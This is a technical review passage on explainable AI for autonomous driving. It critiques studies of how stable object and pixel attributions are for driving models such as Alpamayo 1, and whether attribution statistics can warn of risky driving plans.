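The method avoids coalitions but still took 28.6 seconds to explain one image. Processing images in batches of 32 reduced this to about 0.9 seconds each. For TransFuser, a network that combines a camera with laser measurements and outputs a series of waypoints, Shi and colleagues judged the maps only by eye because the usual measures require a single score.

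### Which methods fit a surrogate

None of these driving studies runs LIME or KernelSHAP on a driving network, and none of their object-level methods fits a surrogate:

| Method | Surrogate | Random step | Access to the network's internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, KernelSHAP | Yes | Choice of combinations | Not needed |
| PixelSHAP | No | Choice of combinations, possibly the model's answers | Not needed |
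| Single-object removal (Nagoya) | No | None | Not needed |
| Aumann-Shapley over blobs | No | None with a fixed start and path | Needed |

Findings about LIME's kernel width or ridge penalty therefore do not apply to PixelSHAP or the Nagoya method, but findings about regions and replacements do, since both methods have to outline objects and paint over them.

Zhang and colleagues state that LIME cannot explain their driving networks because it covers patches of pixels, which are hard to follow across the consecutive frames that the networks take as input. This objection is fair for superpixels, but it does not apply to LIME's regression. An engineer could use each detected object as a region, cover it in both frames and fit the surrogate as usual.

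When a scene has ten objects or fewer, an engineer can run the network on every combination of masked objects and need not choose between the masking methods. The engineer can then calculate the exact single-removal scores, the exact Shapley values and LIME's coefficients from the stored outputs. These outputs also show directly that the car still brakes when only the pedestrian or only the red light is masked, but drives on when both are masked.

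## How stable explanations of perception and driving models have proved in tests

Few researchers have tested whether explanations of street-scene models stay the same when they should. The main results come from a small study of segmentation networks and a larger one of Alpamayo 1, a driving model from Nvidia. Explanations changed considerably in both, though Alpamayo's randomness may account for much of the change in the larger study.

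### Street segmentation at different brightness levels

Mastroianni and Sager-Müller (2024), in *Validation of ML Models from the Field of XAI for Computer Vision*, explained how segmentation networks find cars and people in a street photograph. They compared LIME with two gradient methods, Grad-CAM and a plain saliency map, and with feature ablation, which covers one region at a time and records the change in output.

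Robustness was tested by making the photograph brighter or darker and recomputing the explanations. The score, called average sensitivity, is the difference between the mean attribution over the original image and the mean over the altered one, averaged across brightness levels. A score of 0 is best and 1 is worst.

| Method | Cars | People | Runtime in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 0.005 | 0.005 | 18 |
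| Grad-CAM | 0.043 | 0.022 | 4 |
| Feature ablation | 0.199 | 0.351 | 117 |
| LIME | 0.194 | 0.389 | 144 |

This score compares only the maps' averages, so a method gets a perfect 0 even if its highlight jumps from a car on the left to an equally large car on the right. The saliency map's stability is also less impressive than it looks, because nearly all its pixels were close to zero. Its strongest pixels covered only 0.1% of the cars' area and 0.3% of the people's, which made it useless for finding either.

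LIME and feature ablation got similar scores, although only LIME samples at random, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain most of LIME's change. As in the darkened braking scene, the change may come from the networks themselves, but Mastroianni and Sager-Müller don't report whether the segmentation changed.

The researchers checked the segmentation networks on 122 photographs of Zurich, but the explanation scores seem to rest on a single photograph, which they shrank from 2048 by 1024 pixels to 512 by 256. That sample is too small to establish a ranking of methods.

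*Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) tests faithfulness rather than stability, using several seeds and more than one driving dataset. It measures how a pedestrian detector responds when the highlighted pixels are removed, which doesn't show whether two explanations of the same image agree.

### Removing one object at a time from Alpamayo's view

In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) ranked the objects in street scenes by their influence on Alpamayo 1. They used nuScenes, a public collection of 20-second driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. From each scene they took the front-camera frame with the most objects, and kept 210 frames with 6 to 32 objects each.

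A detector found the objects and a segmentation model traced their outlines. Google's Gemini image tool then removed one object at a time and painted a plausible background in its place. The resulting dataset, Counter-nuScenes, contains 3,062 edited images, about 15 per scene.

Alpamayo 1 can generate several trajectories for the same image. Panda and colleagues averaged them into one path for the original image, with positions p_1 to p_T, and one for each edited image, with positions q_1 to q_T. They scored each object by the average deviation (AD) and the final deviation (FD) between the two paths:

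AD = (1/T) Σ ‖q_t − p_t‖, summed over t = 1 to T

FD = ‖q_T − p_T‖

The method removes one object at a time, so it has no surrogate, kernel width or random sample of combinations. Once the edited images exist, only the driving model can make two runs differ. The researchers ran Alpamayo on the whole dataset three times, with seeds 42, 7 and 123, and ranked the objects in each scene by AD.

Only 5.7% of objects kept their exact rank, and 39.7% of top-three objects stayed in the top three. For FD, the figures were 6.4% and 39.5%.

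Panda and colleagues don't define "kept" or "remain", but they probably mean that an object has the same rank in all three runs. The 5.7% they measured supports this reading. If 15 objects were ordered at random, an object would have the same rank in two runs 1/15 of the time, or 6.7%, so if they had compared only two runs, Alpamayo's ranks would be less stable than a random order.

### Noisy ranks, but not random ones

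If the order were random in all three runs, an object ranked in the top three in one run would have a 3/15 chance of ranking there in each of the other two, and so a 4% chance of ranking there in both. The measured 39.7% is about ten times that chance level.

A second hypothetical case helps in judging what the ranks imply about the model. In this case, a single object determines the trajectory in every scene and always ranks first, while the other 14 have no effect and noise alone decides their order. The table compares both hypothetical cases with the measured ranks. Its first two columns of numbers were calculated for 15 objects and are not results from the study.

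| Across three runs, by AD | Random order | One object matters | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| All objects that keep their exact rank | 0.4% | 7% | 5.7% |
| Top-three objects that keep their exact rank | 0.4% | 34% | 14.6% |
| Top-three objects that stay in the top three | 4% | 35% | 39.7% |
| Average gap between an object's best and worst rank | 7.5 | 6.5 | 4.7 |

Real scenes vary in the number of objects they contain, which changes the chance levels. A random order would keep a top-three object in place 25% of the time in a scene with 6 objects but 1% in a scene with 32. Even so, the ranks clearly contain some information about the scene.

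Panda and colleagues conclude from the unstable ranks that the model rarely relies on a single object. The first and third rows don't support this. A model that relied on exactly one object in every scene would produce almost the same two percentages, because the irrelevant objects would change ranks in every run.

The second row fits the study's conclusion better. If 14.6% of the 630 top-three objects kept their exact rank, about 92 did, so the same object ranked first in all three runs in at most 92 of the 210 scenes, or 44%. But enough noise can also push a truly dominant object out of first place. The study doesn't report how often the first-ranked object stayed first, which would be the most useful figure here.

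The last row suggests that several objects have repeatable effects, because the ranks changed less than they would if only one object mattered.

In 70.5% of scenes, the top object's AD was more than two standard deviations above the scene's average, which Panda and colleagues take as a sign that something in the scene has a disproportionate influence. But even if all 15 values came from the same skewed distribution (an exponential one, for instance), the largest would typically be about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, close to the measured average of 2.43.

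They also suggest that Alpamayo combines cues, such as a person on a crossing and two red lights that all call for a stop. This is plausible. If it does, removing one object at a time would score each cue close to zero, as in the braking scene, and noise would determine much of their order. The study did not test this by removing several cues together.

### Where the driving model's randomness enters

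Alpamayo randomly samples both its short text about the driving situation and the noise that a second network, the action expert, turns into a trajectory, so both can differ between runs.

*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* describes how the action expert learns to do this. In training, it receives mixtures of noise ε and a recorded driving action a,

z_t = (1 − t) ε + t a

where t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recorded action). The network learns to predict the direction from the noise to the action, a − ε. On the road there is no recorded action, so the network starts from a new draw of noise and follows its predicted directions in several small steps. If the scene allows two reasonable plans, such as passing a parked van or waiting behind it, different starting noise can lead to different plans.

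Alpamayo 1 generates one trajectory by default, according to *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026). Users can ask for more but get little help in choosing between them. The released version of the model's successor, Alpamayo 1.5, attaches no confidence or likelihood to its trajectories, according to *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026). Averaging several trajectories, as Panda and colleagues did, reduces the noise, but they don't state how many they used.

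Any noise remaining in the original path affects the FD of every object in the scene. Suppose that removing a pedestrian really moves the end of the path forward by 0.5 m, while removing a tree has no effect. If the original run ends 0.5 m too far forward, the pedestrian gets an FD of 0 and the tree gets 0.5 m. Another seed could restore the correct order without any change in how the model treats the two objects.

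Averaging the deviations over seeds doesn't fully solve this problem, because a deviation is a length and can't be negative. If noise shifts the difference between two paths by about 0.3 m along each axis, an object with no effect has an average deviation of 0.38 m, regardless of the number of seeds. For comparison, the average AD for cars in Counter-nuScenes was 0.35 m. Averaging the displacements as vectors would let the noise cancel, leaving about 0.04 m after 100 seeds.

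### The missing control

A direct check would be to run the unaltered image again with another seed and measure how far apart the two original paths are. If removing an object moves the path no further than that, the object has no demonstrable effect. Panda and colleagues report no such rerun, although it would have added only 210 images to each run of about 3,270.

The closest available figures come from *BADAS-3.0* (2026), which reports Alpamayo 1.5's errors on unaltered scenes with three seeds. The average error was 2.12, 1.86 and 1.92 m on nuScenes, and 0.95, 0.92 and 0.90 m on Nvidia's own driving data, where the seed mattered much less. These figures measure distance from the path the car actually took, not distance between runs, and they concern a later model. But they are averages over many scenes, so the seed must often have a larger effect on individual scenes, which could easily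 be as large as the effect of removing a car.

Another result in the Counter-nuScenes study also looks like noise. Removing an object brought Alpamayo's best trajectory closer to the human driver's path in 49.3% of cases, but removals with no effect beyond noise would do the same about half the time. Panda and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that the model processes the image as a whole.

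The researchers also measured how much each removal changed the signal that the language model passes to the action expert. In 16.9% of cases, the signal changed less than usual but the trajectory's error changed more than usual. They infer that the action expert amplifies tiny differences or that some influence bypasses the signal they measured. Changing the action expert's starting noise between runs would produce the same pattern, and they don't say whether they kept that noise fixed.

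The random noise can be kept fixed, as the exact repeat of a trajectory in *VLADriveBench* showed. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) compares each edited image only with the original image run on the same seed, and repeats the comparison for three seeds. This pairing prevents an unrelated draw of noise from being mistaken for the effect of an object, but some randomness remains because an edited image can change the text that the model writes.

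Manalu and colleagues removed objects that the models had named in their reasoning, including 157 for Alpamayo 1.5. The new reasoning never mentioned the removed object as present. This shows that a single object can affect Alpamayo's reasoning, but the trajectory didn't always follow the new text. They tested one named object at a time and didn't rank the others, so their study can't replace the control missing from Counter-nuScenes.

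### A still picture from one camera

Panda and colleagues zeroed the images from every camera except the front one and gave Alpamayo a single still frame. This setup makes it easier to remove an object consistently, but it differs greatly from the model's normal input. Alpamayo 1.5, for instance, takes four consecutive frames and 1.6 seconds of the car's own movement, as *Beyond Waypoint Regression* describes.

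In some of the study's scenes, a pedestrian who had already crossed the road oddly ranked above one who was stepping into the car's path. The still frame may explain this, because it gives only indirect clues about which way people are moving.

Missing camera images can also move the path more than a missing object does. When Manalu and colleagues blanked all camera input, the trajectories of two Alpamayo versions moved by an average of 3.2 to 3.3 m, several times the average AD of any object class in Counter-nuScenes. Blanking only the side cameras should have a smaller effect, but nobody has measured how much it changes the ranks.

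Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) found some evidence in *ReactBench-AD* that unusual input weakens the response to objects. They inserted a standing pedestrian into the car's path, two seconds ahead. On Nvidia's own data, showing Alpamayo 1.5 the pedestrian raised its share of safe plans by 35.7 percentage points. On another dataset, where the model received only three front-facing cameras and frames five times as far apart, the gain was 17.6 points. The scenes and the definition of a safe plan also differed, so the input probably accounts for only part of the gap.

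Ordinary changes to the image can also affect the plan. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) made two edited versions of street scenes with a pedestrian near the car's path, one without the pedestrian and one darkened to resemble night. For all six driving models they tested, darkening moved the plan further than removing the pedestrian did. The effect of removal was between 0.23 and 0.47 times that of darkening, and 0.25 times for Alpamayo 1.5.

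An object ranking from the darkened frame would therefore explain a different plan, and the change would come from the driving model. Yang and colleagues fixed the noise for one model, DiffusionDrive, but don't mention doing so for Alpamayo. If seed noise inflated both of Alpamayo's measurements, the true ratio is probably further below 1.

### Large objects and red lights

Object size clearly affected rank in Counter-nuScenes. The first-ranked object covered an average of 38,706 pixels, the second-ranked 13,932, and objects below fifth place fewer than 5,000. Across all objects the relationship was weaker, with a rank correlation of 0.22 between area and AD.

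Large objects are often close to the car, so they should matter more. Removing a lorry also requires the inpainting tool to fill in a larger piece of street, and the model may react to the filled-in area. Yang and colleagues tested for this by pasting inpainted patches onto empty road. The patches had 5 to 17% of the effect of removing a pedestrian. That is reassuring for their edits, but they used a different inpainting model and removed only pedestrians. Counter-nuScenes has no comparable check for buses and lorries.

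Size also affects how often each class ranks first. An object chosen at random has a 6.9% chance of ranking first, since there are 210 first places for 3,062 objects. Buses ranked first in 19.1% of their appearances and trucks in 16.4%, while people (7.9%) and traffic lights (7.7%) were only slightly above chance. Cars ranked first in the most scenes, 78, but they were also the most common class, and only 5.0% of them ranked first.

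Removing a red traffic light moved the path by an average of 0.76 m and the final position by 2.24 m, compared with 0.23 m and 0.67 m for a green one. This is consistent with Alpamayo stopping for red lights, but the evidence is limited because the software could identify the colour of only 119 of the 531 lights, and Panda and colleagues don't report how many were red.

They suggest that a car waiting at a red light has a more predictable trajectory, so removing an object changes it more. If so, removing a parked car from the same scene might have a similar effect, and we would learn little about the lights from the difference. Comparing each light with similarly sized objects in the same frame would distinguish the two explanations.

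The preprint also contains several errors. The share of objects that kept their exact rank is 5.6% in the text but 5.7% in the table. In the text, 14.6% is the share of top-three objects that stayed in the top three, but in the table it is the share of them that kept their exact rank. The table is more credible because it lists both shares separately. One analysis covers 2,975 objects instead of 3,062 and describes 360 as the top quarter, although a quarter would be about 744. The text still has the placeholder "X, Y m" for the deviation for buses. The introduction calls AD and FD "seed-stable", which is hard to reconcile with the ranks.

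### Equally accurate models with different explanations

*Rashomon in the Streets* (Spieker, Betten and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the network itself changes, rather than only its random draws, as in Counter-nuScenes. The title refers to the Rashomon effect, in which many models perform about equally well on the same data but work differently.

The models took as input graphs of 2,131 driving scenes from nuScenes, rather than camera images. The graphs record how far apart objects are, how they move and their relative positions. The models learned to predict the car's action, such as steering left at normal speed, and to identify the object that caused it. The researchers trained 100 boosted-tree models, which combine many small decision trees, and 116 graph neural networks, of which they kept the 32 whose performance came within 5% of the best.

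They then ranked about 40 features of each scene by importance, using SHAP, and measured how well the models' rankings agreed. Kendall's W, the main measure, is

W = 12 S / (m² (n³ − n))

where m is the number of models, n is the number of features, and S measures how much the features' rank totals differ. If all the models agree, some features collect only high ranks and others only low ones, and W is 1. If the rankings are unrelated, the totals are nearly equal and W is close to 0.

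The average W was 0.32 for the boosted trees and 0.07 for the graph networks, which corresponds to an average rank correlation between two models of about 0.31 and 0.04, respectively. Two graph networks therefore agreed hardly more than two random rankings would. The models agreed much more on the most influential features, with chance-corrected values between 0.6 and 0.9, which suggests that much of the disagreement concerns features that matter little.

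Restricting the comparison to correct predictions raised W to 0.40 for the trees and 0.14 for the graph networks. The increase for the graph networks may be an artefact, because W tends to be higher when fewer models are compared, and a single model always agrees perfectly with itself. That could explain why the highest W for any scene was exactly 1, and why the chance-corrected measure showed less agreement among the graph networks after the restriction.

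Spieker and colleagues suggest that ambiguous explanations are inherent in the problem and not just a result of the modelling. Their results make this doubtful, because explanations for the same scenes differed far more among the graph networks than among the trees. They also don't report rerunning the explainer on a single model, so some of the disagreement may come from the explainer.

Taking more samples or averaging over seeds wouldn't remove this kind of disagreement, because the models may really rely on different features. An average over the 32 graph networks could show which features most of them use, but not which ones the network in a particular car relied on.

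### No test on consecutive frames

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how much explanations of a driving model change from one video frame to the next. This is a serious gap because a car processes video, and consecutive frames are the most natural example of nearly identical inputs.

Researchers have developed suitable measures in other fields. *A Quantitative Evaluation Framework for Temporal Explainability in Echocardiographic Video Segmentation* (2026) compares Grad-CAM maps of heart ultrasound videos. For a video with maps H_1 to H_T, its consistency score is the average correlation between neighbouring maps:

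C = (1/(T − 1)) Σ corr(H_t, H_{t+1}), summed over t = 1 to T − 1

It also tracks how far the centre of the highlighted area moves and how much the strongest 20% of each map overlaps with that of the next. *Extending Information Bottleneck Attribution to Video Sequences* (2025) uses similar measures of overlap and movement.

These scores would need changes for use in traffic. When a pedestrian ten pixels wide moves ten pixels to the side between frames, a map that follows the pedestrian perfectly does not overlap with the map for the previous frame, whereas a map that always highlights the centre of the image would get a perfect score.

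For driving, the closest work is *Real-Time Incremental Explanations for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (2024), which saves time by carrying a detector's saliency map over from one frame to the next instead of computing a new one. It then checks that the highlighted pixels alone are still enough for the detector to find the object. This check is useful, but agreement between the maps would be weak evidence of stability, because each one derives from an earlier map.

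A better test would track each object through the video and compare its attribution in neighbouring frames, using the same random seeds for both. It would also record the planned trajectory, since an object's importance should change when the plan does.

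## Whether attributions can warn of risky driving plans

Attribution maps that are too unreliable to explain a single driving decision may still contain useful information across thousands of decisions. If two runs on the braking scene swap the attribution values of the pedestrian and the red light, the object ranked most important changes, much as Alpamayo's object ranks changed between seeds in Counter-nuScenes. But the concentration of the attributions stays the same, because it doesn't depend on which object has which value.

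Random errors that do affect such a number weaken its correlation with danger but don't remove it. Suppose an engineer calculates the number twice for every frame, and the two sets of values correlate at r. If the errors are unrelated to the danger, the measured correlation with danger is √r times what error-free maps would give. With r = 0.5, a true correlation of 0.42 is measured as 0.30.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, looked for such a relationship in three end-to-end planners that take images from six cameras. (This is a separate paper from *Beyond the Leaderboard*, whose first author is also called Yang.)

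### Finding the regions that support a plan

The method first divides all six images into superpixels, so its maps depend on that division as LIME's do. For any set S of superpixels, it runs the planner once with only S visible and once with only S hidden, and compares both trajectories with the original one, ŷ:

F(S) = −λ₁ ‖ŷ(only S) − ŷ‖ + λ₂ ‖ŷ(all but S) − ŷ‖

The first term rewards sets that are sufficient to reproduce the plan, and the second rewards sets whose removal changes it. λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two.

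A greedy search then builds S by adding, at each step, the superpixel that raises F the most. That increase is the superpixel's attribution. Trying every superpixel in six images at every step would take too long, so the search first ranks groups of neighbouring superpixels, then ranks the superpixels within each group, treating all higher-ranked groups as already selected. This is much faster, but the order of the groups is final, so a distant traffic light grouped with unimportant buildings can't rank above any superpixel in a higher-ranked group.

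In the braking scene, this score avoids the main weakness of single-object removal. Suppose the planned paths for stopping and driving on differ by 10 m, and λ₁ and λ₂ are both 1. The search first picks the pedestrian or the red light and gains 10, because either one alone reproduces the stop. Adding the other gains another 10, because hiding both makes the car drive on. Each cause therefore gets an attribution of 10, and the parked car and the tree get 0, whereas removing one object at a time gives both causes 0. But if the model brakes only when both causes are visible, the attributions are again 10 and 10, so this method can't distinguish the two models any better than LIME can.

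### Three numbers for each map

Yang and colleagues take the absolute values of the attributions and scale them to add up to 1 across all the pixels in the six images. Writing p_i for the share of pixel i, the entropy of the map is

H = −Σ p_i log p_i

If K pixels share the attribution equally, the entropy H is log K, so halving the highlighted area lowers H by about 0.69. H does not depend on where the pixels are.

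The second statistic, within-camera spatial variance, does take position into account. It is the average squared distance of the attribution from its centre in each camera, averaged across cameras with each weighted by its share of the total attribution. The variance is higher when the highlighted pixels cover two cars at opposite edges of an image than when the same number of pixels are in one spot.

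The third is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. With m_c as the total attribution in camera c, it is

G = Σ_c Σ_c′ |m_c − m_c′| / (12 Σ_c m_c)

G is 0 if all six cameras have equal totals and 5/6 if one camera has everything.

Yang and colleagues expected risky plans to rely on too little evidence, which would mean low entropy, low variance and a high Gini coefficient. Their results don't show whether this is true, because they reversed the signs of the statistics where necessary to make larger values always mean more risk, and they don't report which ones they reversed. In their discussion, they mention that both concentrated and diffuse attributions might accompany risk. Anyone designing an alarm would need to know which of these patterns should trigger it.

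A high Gini coefficient can also be normal for a particular planner. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) removed the rear camera's image from the input to iPad, another end-to-end planner, and the internal features they monitored didn't change. If a planner ignores a camera, that camera gets no attribution in either safe or dangerous scenes. If the other five cameras share the attribution equally, G is 1/6 in every scene, so only departures from the planner's usual value could indicate danger.

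### Results on nuScenes

The tests used the 150 validation scenes of nuScenes and two measures of risk. Trajectory error is the average distance between the planned positions and those of the human driver. A plan counts as a collision if the car's outline overlaps another object's box at any planned position. Yang and colleagues used the three statistics together in a linear regression to predict trajectory error and a logistic regression to predict collisions.

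They report the collision results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen plan with a collision gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen plan without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score gives 1. In the table, all rows except the first show AUROC for collisions:

| | BridgeAD | UniAD | GenAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with trajectory error | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
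| All three statistics | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| All three, on scenes not used for fitting | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Entropy alone | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Spatial variance alone | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Gini coefficient alone | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Object layout alone | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| All three, from RISE maps | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.73 |

For the third row, the regressions were fitted on 80% of the scenes and tested on the rest, in 20 random splits. The result held on the test scenes, so the signal isn't specific to the scenes used for fitting. But it does depend on the planner. Entropy was the best single statistic for BridgeAD and UniAD but one of the weakest for GenAD, so an alarm tuned on one planner can't be assumed to work on another.

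Among 1,000 plans from new scenes, flagging the 100 with the highest predicted error would catch about 40 of the 100 worst, four times as many as picking plans at random. The other 60 or so warnings would be for plans with less serious errors, and about 60 of the worst plans would go unflagged.

Yang and colleagues give no such figures for collisions, which matter more and are probably rarer. Suppose 1% of plans end in a collision, and the risk scores for collision plans and safe plans follow bell curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 0.77, a threshold that catches half the collisions also flags about 15% of the safe plans, so only about one warning in 30 is correct. Yang and colleagues warn against treating the AUROC as a safety certificate.

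### Whether the maps add anything

Crowded scenes could produce both unusual attribution maps and bad plans. To check this, Yang and colleagues predicted collisions from the number of visible objects, their spread within each image and their distribution across the cameras. These predictors reached an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.64, so the attribution statistics contain information beyond the object layout.

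Ten further properties of the scene, including the car's speed and the number of objects within five metres, narrowed the gap. Together they scored 0.70 for BridgeAD and 0.69 for UniAD. For GenAD they scored only 0.48, although speed alone scored 0.65. A regression should rarely do so much worse than its best input on the data used to fit it, so the GenAD comparison is hard to trust. Speed alone also predicted UniAD's trajectory error better than all three attribution statistics, with a correlation of 0.40 compared with 0.30. Combining the statistics with the ten properties raised the correlation to 0.48, so the maps added some information for UniAD.

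Yang and colleagues left the planned trajectory's length and curvature out of these comparisons because both are too closely related to the error they wanted to predict. That is reasonable for a study of what the maps reflect. But a monitor in a car already has the planned trajectory, so a map is useful only if it adds information that the trajectory doesn't.

In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) ran this kind of test on VAD, another planner, also with nuScenes. A small network given only the car's motion, the driving command and the planned trajectory predicted errors above 2 m with an AUROC of 0.924. A network given VAD's internal features instead reached 0.868, and adding those features to the first network brought no clear improvement. The test did not include attribution maps, but warnings based on them would also have to outperform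 the first network.

The simple information was less useful for predicting physical danger, with an AUROC of only 0.70 for whether the plan would pass within 1 m of another road user. Attribution therefore has more room to help predict collisions than trajectory error, although the two studies used different planners and definitions of risk.

Advani and colleagues also show that a high AUROC can mislead. The driving command alone, such as "turn left", predicted large heading errors with an AUROC of 0.795, because such errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. Within sharp turns, every monitor they tested performed close to chance. Attribution statistics might also detect turns rather than bad plans. Reporting their AUROC separately for turns and straight roads would show whether they do.

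### What RISE shows about stability

Replacing the original attribution maps with ones from RISE, which scores regions by covering random parts of the image, lowered the average AUROC from 0.77 to 0.67. This is still above chance (0.5), so the signal doesn't come only from the greedy search. For GenAD, the most informative statistic changed from spatial variance to the Gini coefficient.

Yang and colleagues attribute the weaker result to RISE's lower faithfulness. When they uncovered regions in order of importance, the planner returned to its original trajectory more slowly with RISE's order than with theirs. Sampling noise could also lower AUROC, since it weakens any real relationship. Running RISE with two seeds would show how much of the drop comes from noise. A third method, EAGLE, produced more faithful maps than either, so it should predict collisions best if faithfulness is the reason,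 but the paper compares EAGLE only on faithfulness and speed.

The abstract calls the risk signal stable, but this refers to the replacement by RISE. There were no tests of repeated runs on the same image or of maps for slightly altered images. Repeated runs are a minor concern for the greedy search, which has no random step, as long as the planner always returns the same trajectory. Altered images are a greater concern because the search depends on a series of choices, and a small change in one output can change which region comes first and therefore what every later region adds.

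The three statistics are based on the idea that a plan supported by little evidence changes easily when something covers that evidence. An engineer could also test this idea by darkening or partly covering frames with high and low risk scores and checking whether the plans change more in the high-scoring frames.

### Earlier warning systems

In *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019) trained a second network to predict the steering errors of Nvidia's PilotNet. Its input was PilotNet's saliency map, made with VisualBackprop, rather than the camera image. They trained PilotNet weakly because a very accurate network would have made too few mistakes for the second network to learn from.

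They counted a steering error of more than five degrees as unsafe and measured the share of unsafe cases that the second network caught:

| Steering angle | From saliency maps | From camera images |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30° | 42% | 18% |
| 30–60° | 56% | 51% |
| 60–90° | 68% | 68% |

The maps helped mainly at small steering angles. They may have helped because they show how PilotNet processed the image, which the image alone doesn't. But Mohseni and colleagues don't report a false alarm rate, and a network that always predicts failure would catch every failure. They also call their results preliminary, and a weakly trained network may fail in ways that a good one doesn't.

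ThirdEye raises an alarm when a driving network's attention map looks unusual. Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022) report in *ThirdEye* that it predicted 98% of failures in a simulator, up to three seconds ahead. A later comparison, *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), favours deep ensembles, which train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a warning. The ensembles caught most failures without a false alarm, and the paper describes them as fast enough for real-time use.

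No driving study from 2025 or 2026 appears to use frame-to-frame changes in attribution as a warning. Earlier monitoring systems outside driving, such as Amazon's SageMaker Model Monitor, look for gradual shifts in attributions across many inputs, where random errors largely average out. But an alarm that compares only two frames picks up the errors in both attribution maps, so an unstable explainer would trigger it even on an empty road.

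### What each use requires of a single map

A runtime monitor needs a risk score that separates good plans from bad ones, even if nobody can interpret the maps behind it. The AUROC of 0.77 already includes the effect of any noise in those maps. The false alarm rate is a stricter requirement. At ten frames per second, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of frames raises six false alarms a minute. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, therefore judge monitors by both the safety they add and whether the car can still complete its trip.

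A monitor also has to be fast. The greedy search took 174 seconds per frame for GenAD, 268 for BridgeAD and 1,270 for UniAD. At 50 km/h, a car travels 2.4 km in 174 seconds. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't run in real time. They also evaluated the planners on recorded drives, where the plans didn't control the car (open-loop evaluation), so their results can't show whether a warning would have come early enough to prevent a crash.

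*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RiskMonitor, which estimates collision risk without attribution, using the planner's internal features and the predicted paths of other road users. On nuScenes, with the threshold set to catch half the collisions, between 46.5% and 63.1% of its warnings were correct, depending on the planner. In a simulator of dangerous situations, braking to a standstill after a warning reduced UniAD's collision rate from 63.9% to 23.7%. About half the plans there led to a collision, so false alarms were a smaller problem than they would be in normal traffic. Still, this reduction in collisions is much stronger evidence for a monitor than an open-loop AUROC.

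Engineers can debug with maps that are slow to compute or sometimes wrong, because they can test what the maps suggest. *XMutant* (2025) uses local explanations to search for inputs that make a network fail. If an explanation is wrong, the search takes longer, but any failure it finds is still real. Motzkus and Bernhard warn that relevance maps may be deceptive, for instance when a feature represents lighting or weather rather than an object. They therefore suppressed features they suspected of causing errors and checked whether the driving scores improved. Engineers still need maps stable enough to suggest the same fault twice.

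The risk statistics are less useful for debugging when a recording includes the human driver's path, because an engineer can then calculate the trajectory error directly instead of predicting it from a map. The statistics could still help sort known failures, for example by separating plans that relied on a single camera from plans that relied on several.

A single attribution map has to meet the strictest requirements when it is meant for passengers, since they can't check it. According to the research that Zablocki and colleagues review, explanations build more trust when they come before the car acts, and they should be short because too much information can make passengers anxious. A map for passengers therefore has to be fast, correct for that particular decision, and steady from frame to frame unless the reason for the decision changes. Showing its uncertainty would be more honest,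 but one study in the review found that telling users about the system's uncertainty can reduce their trust.
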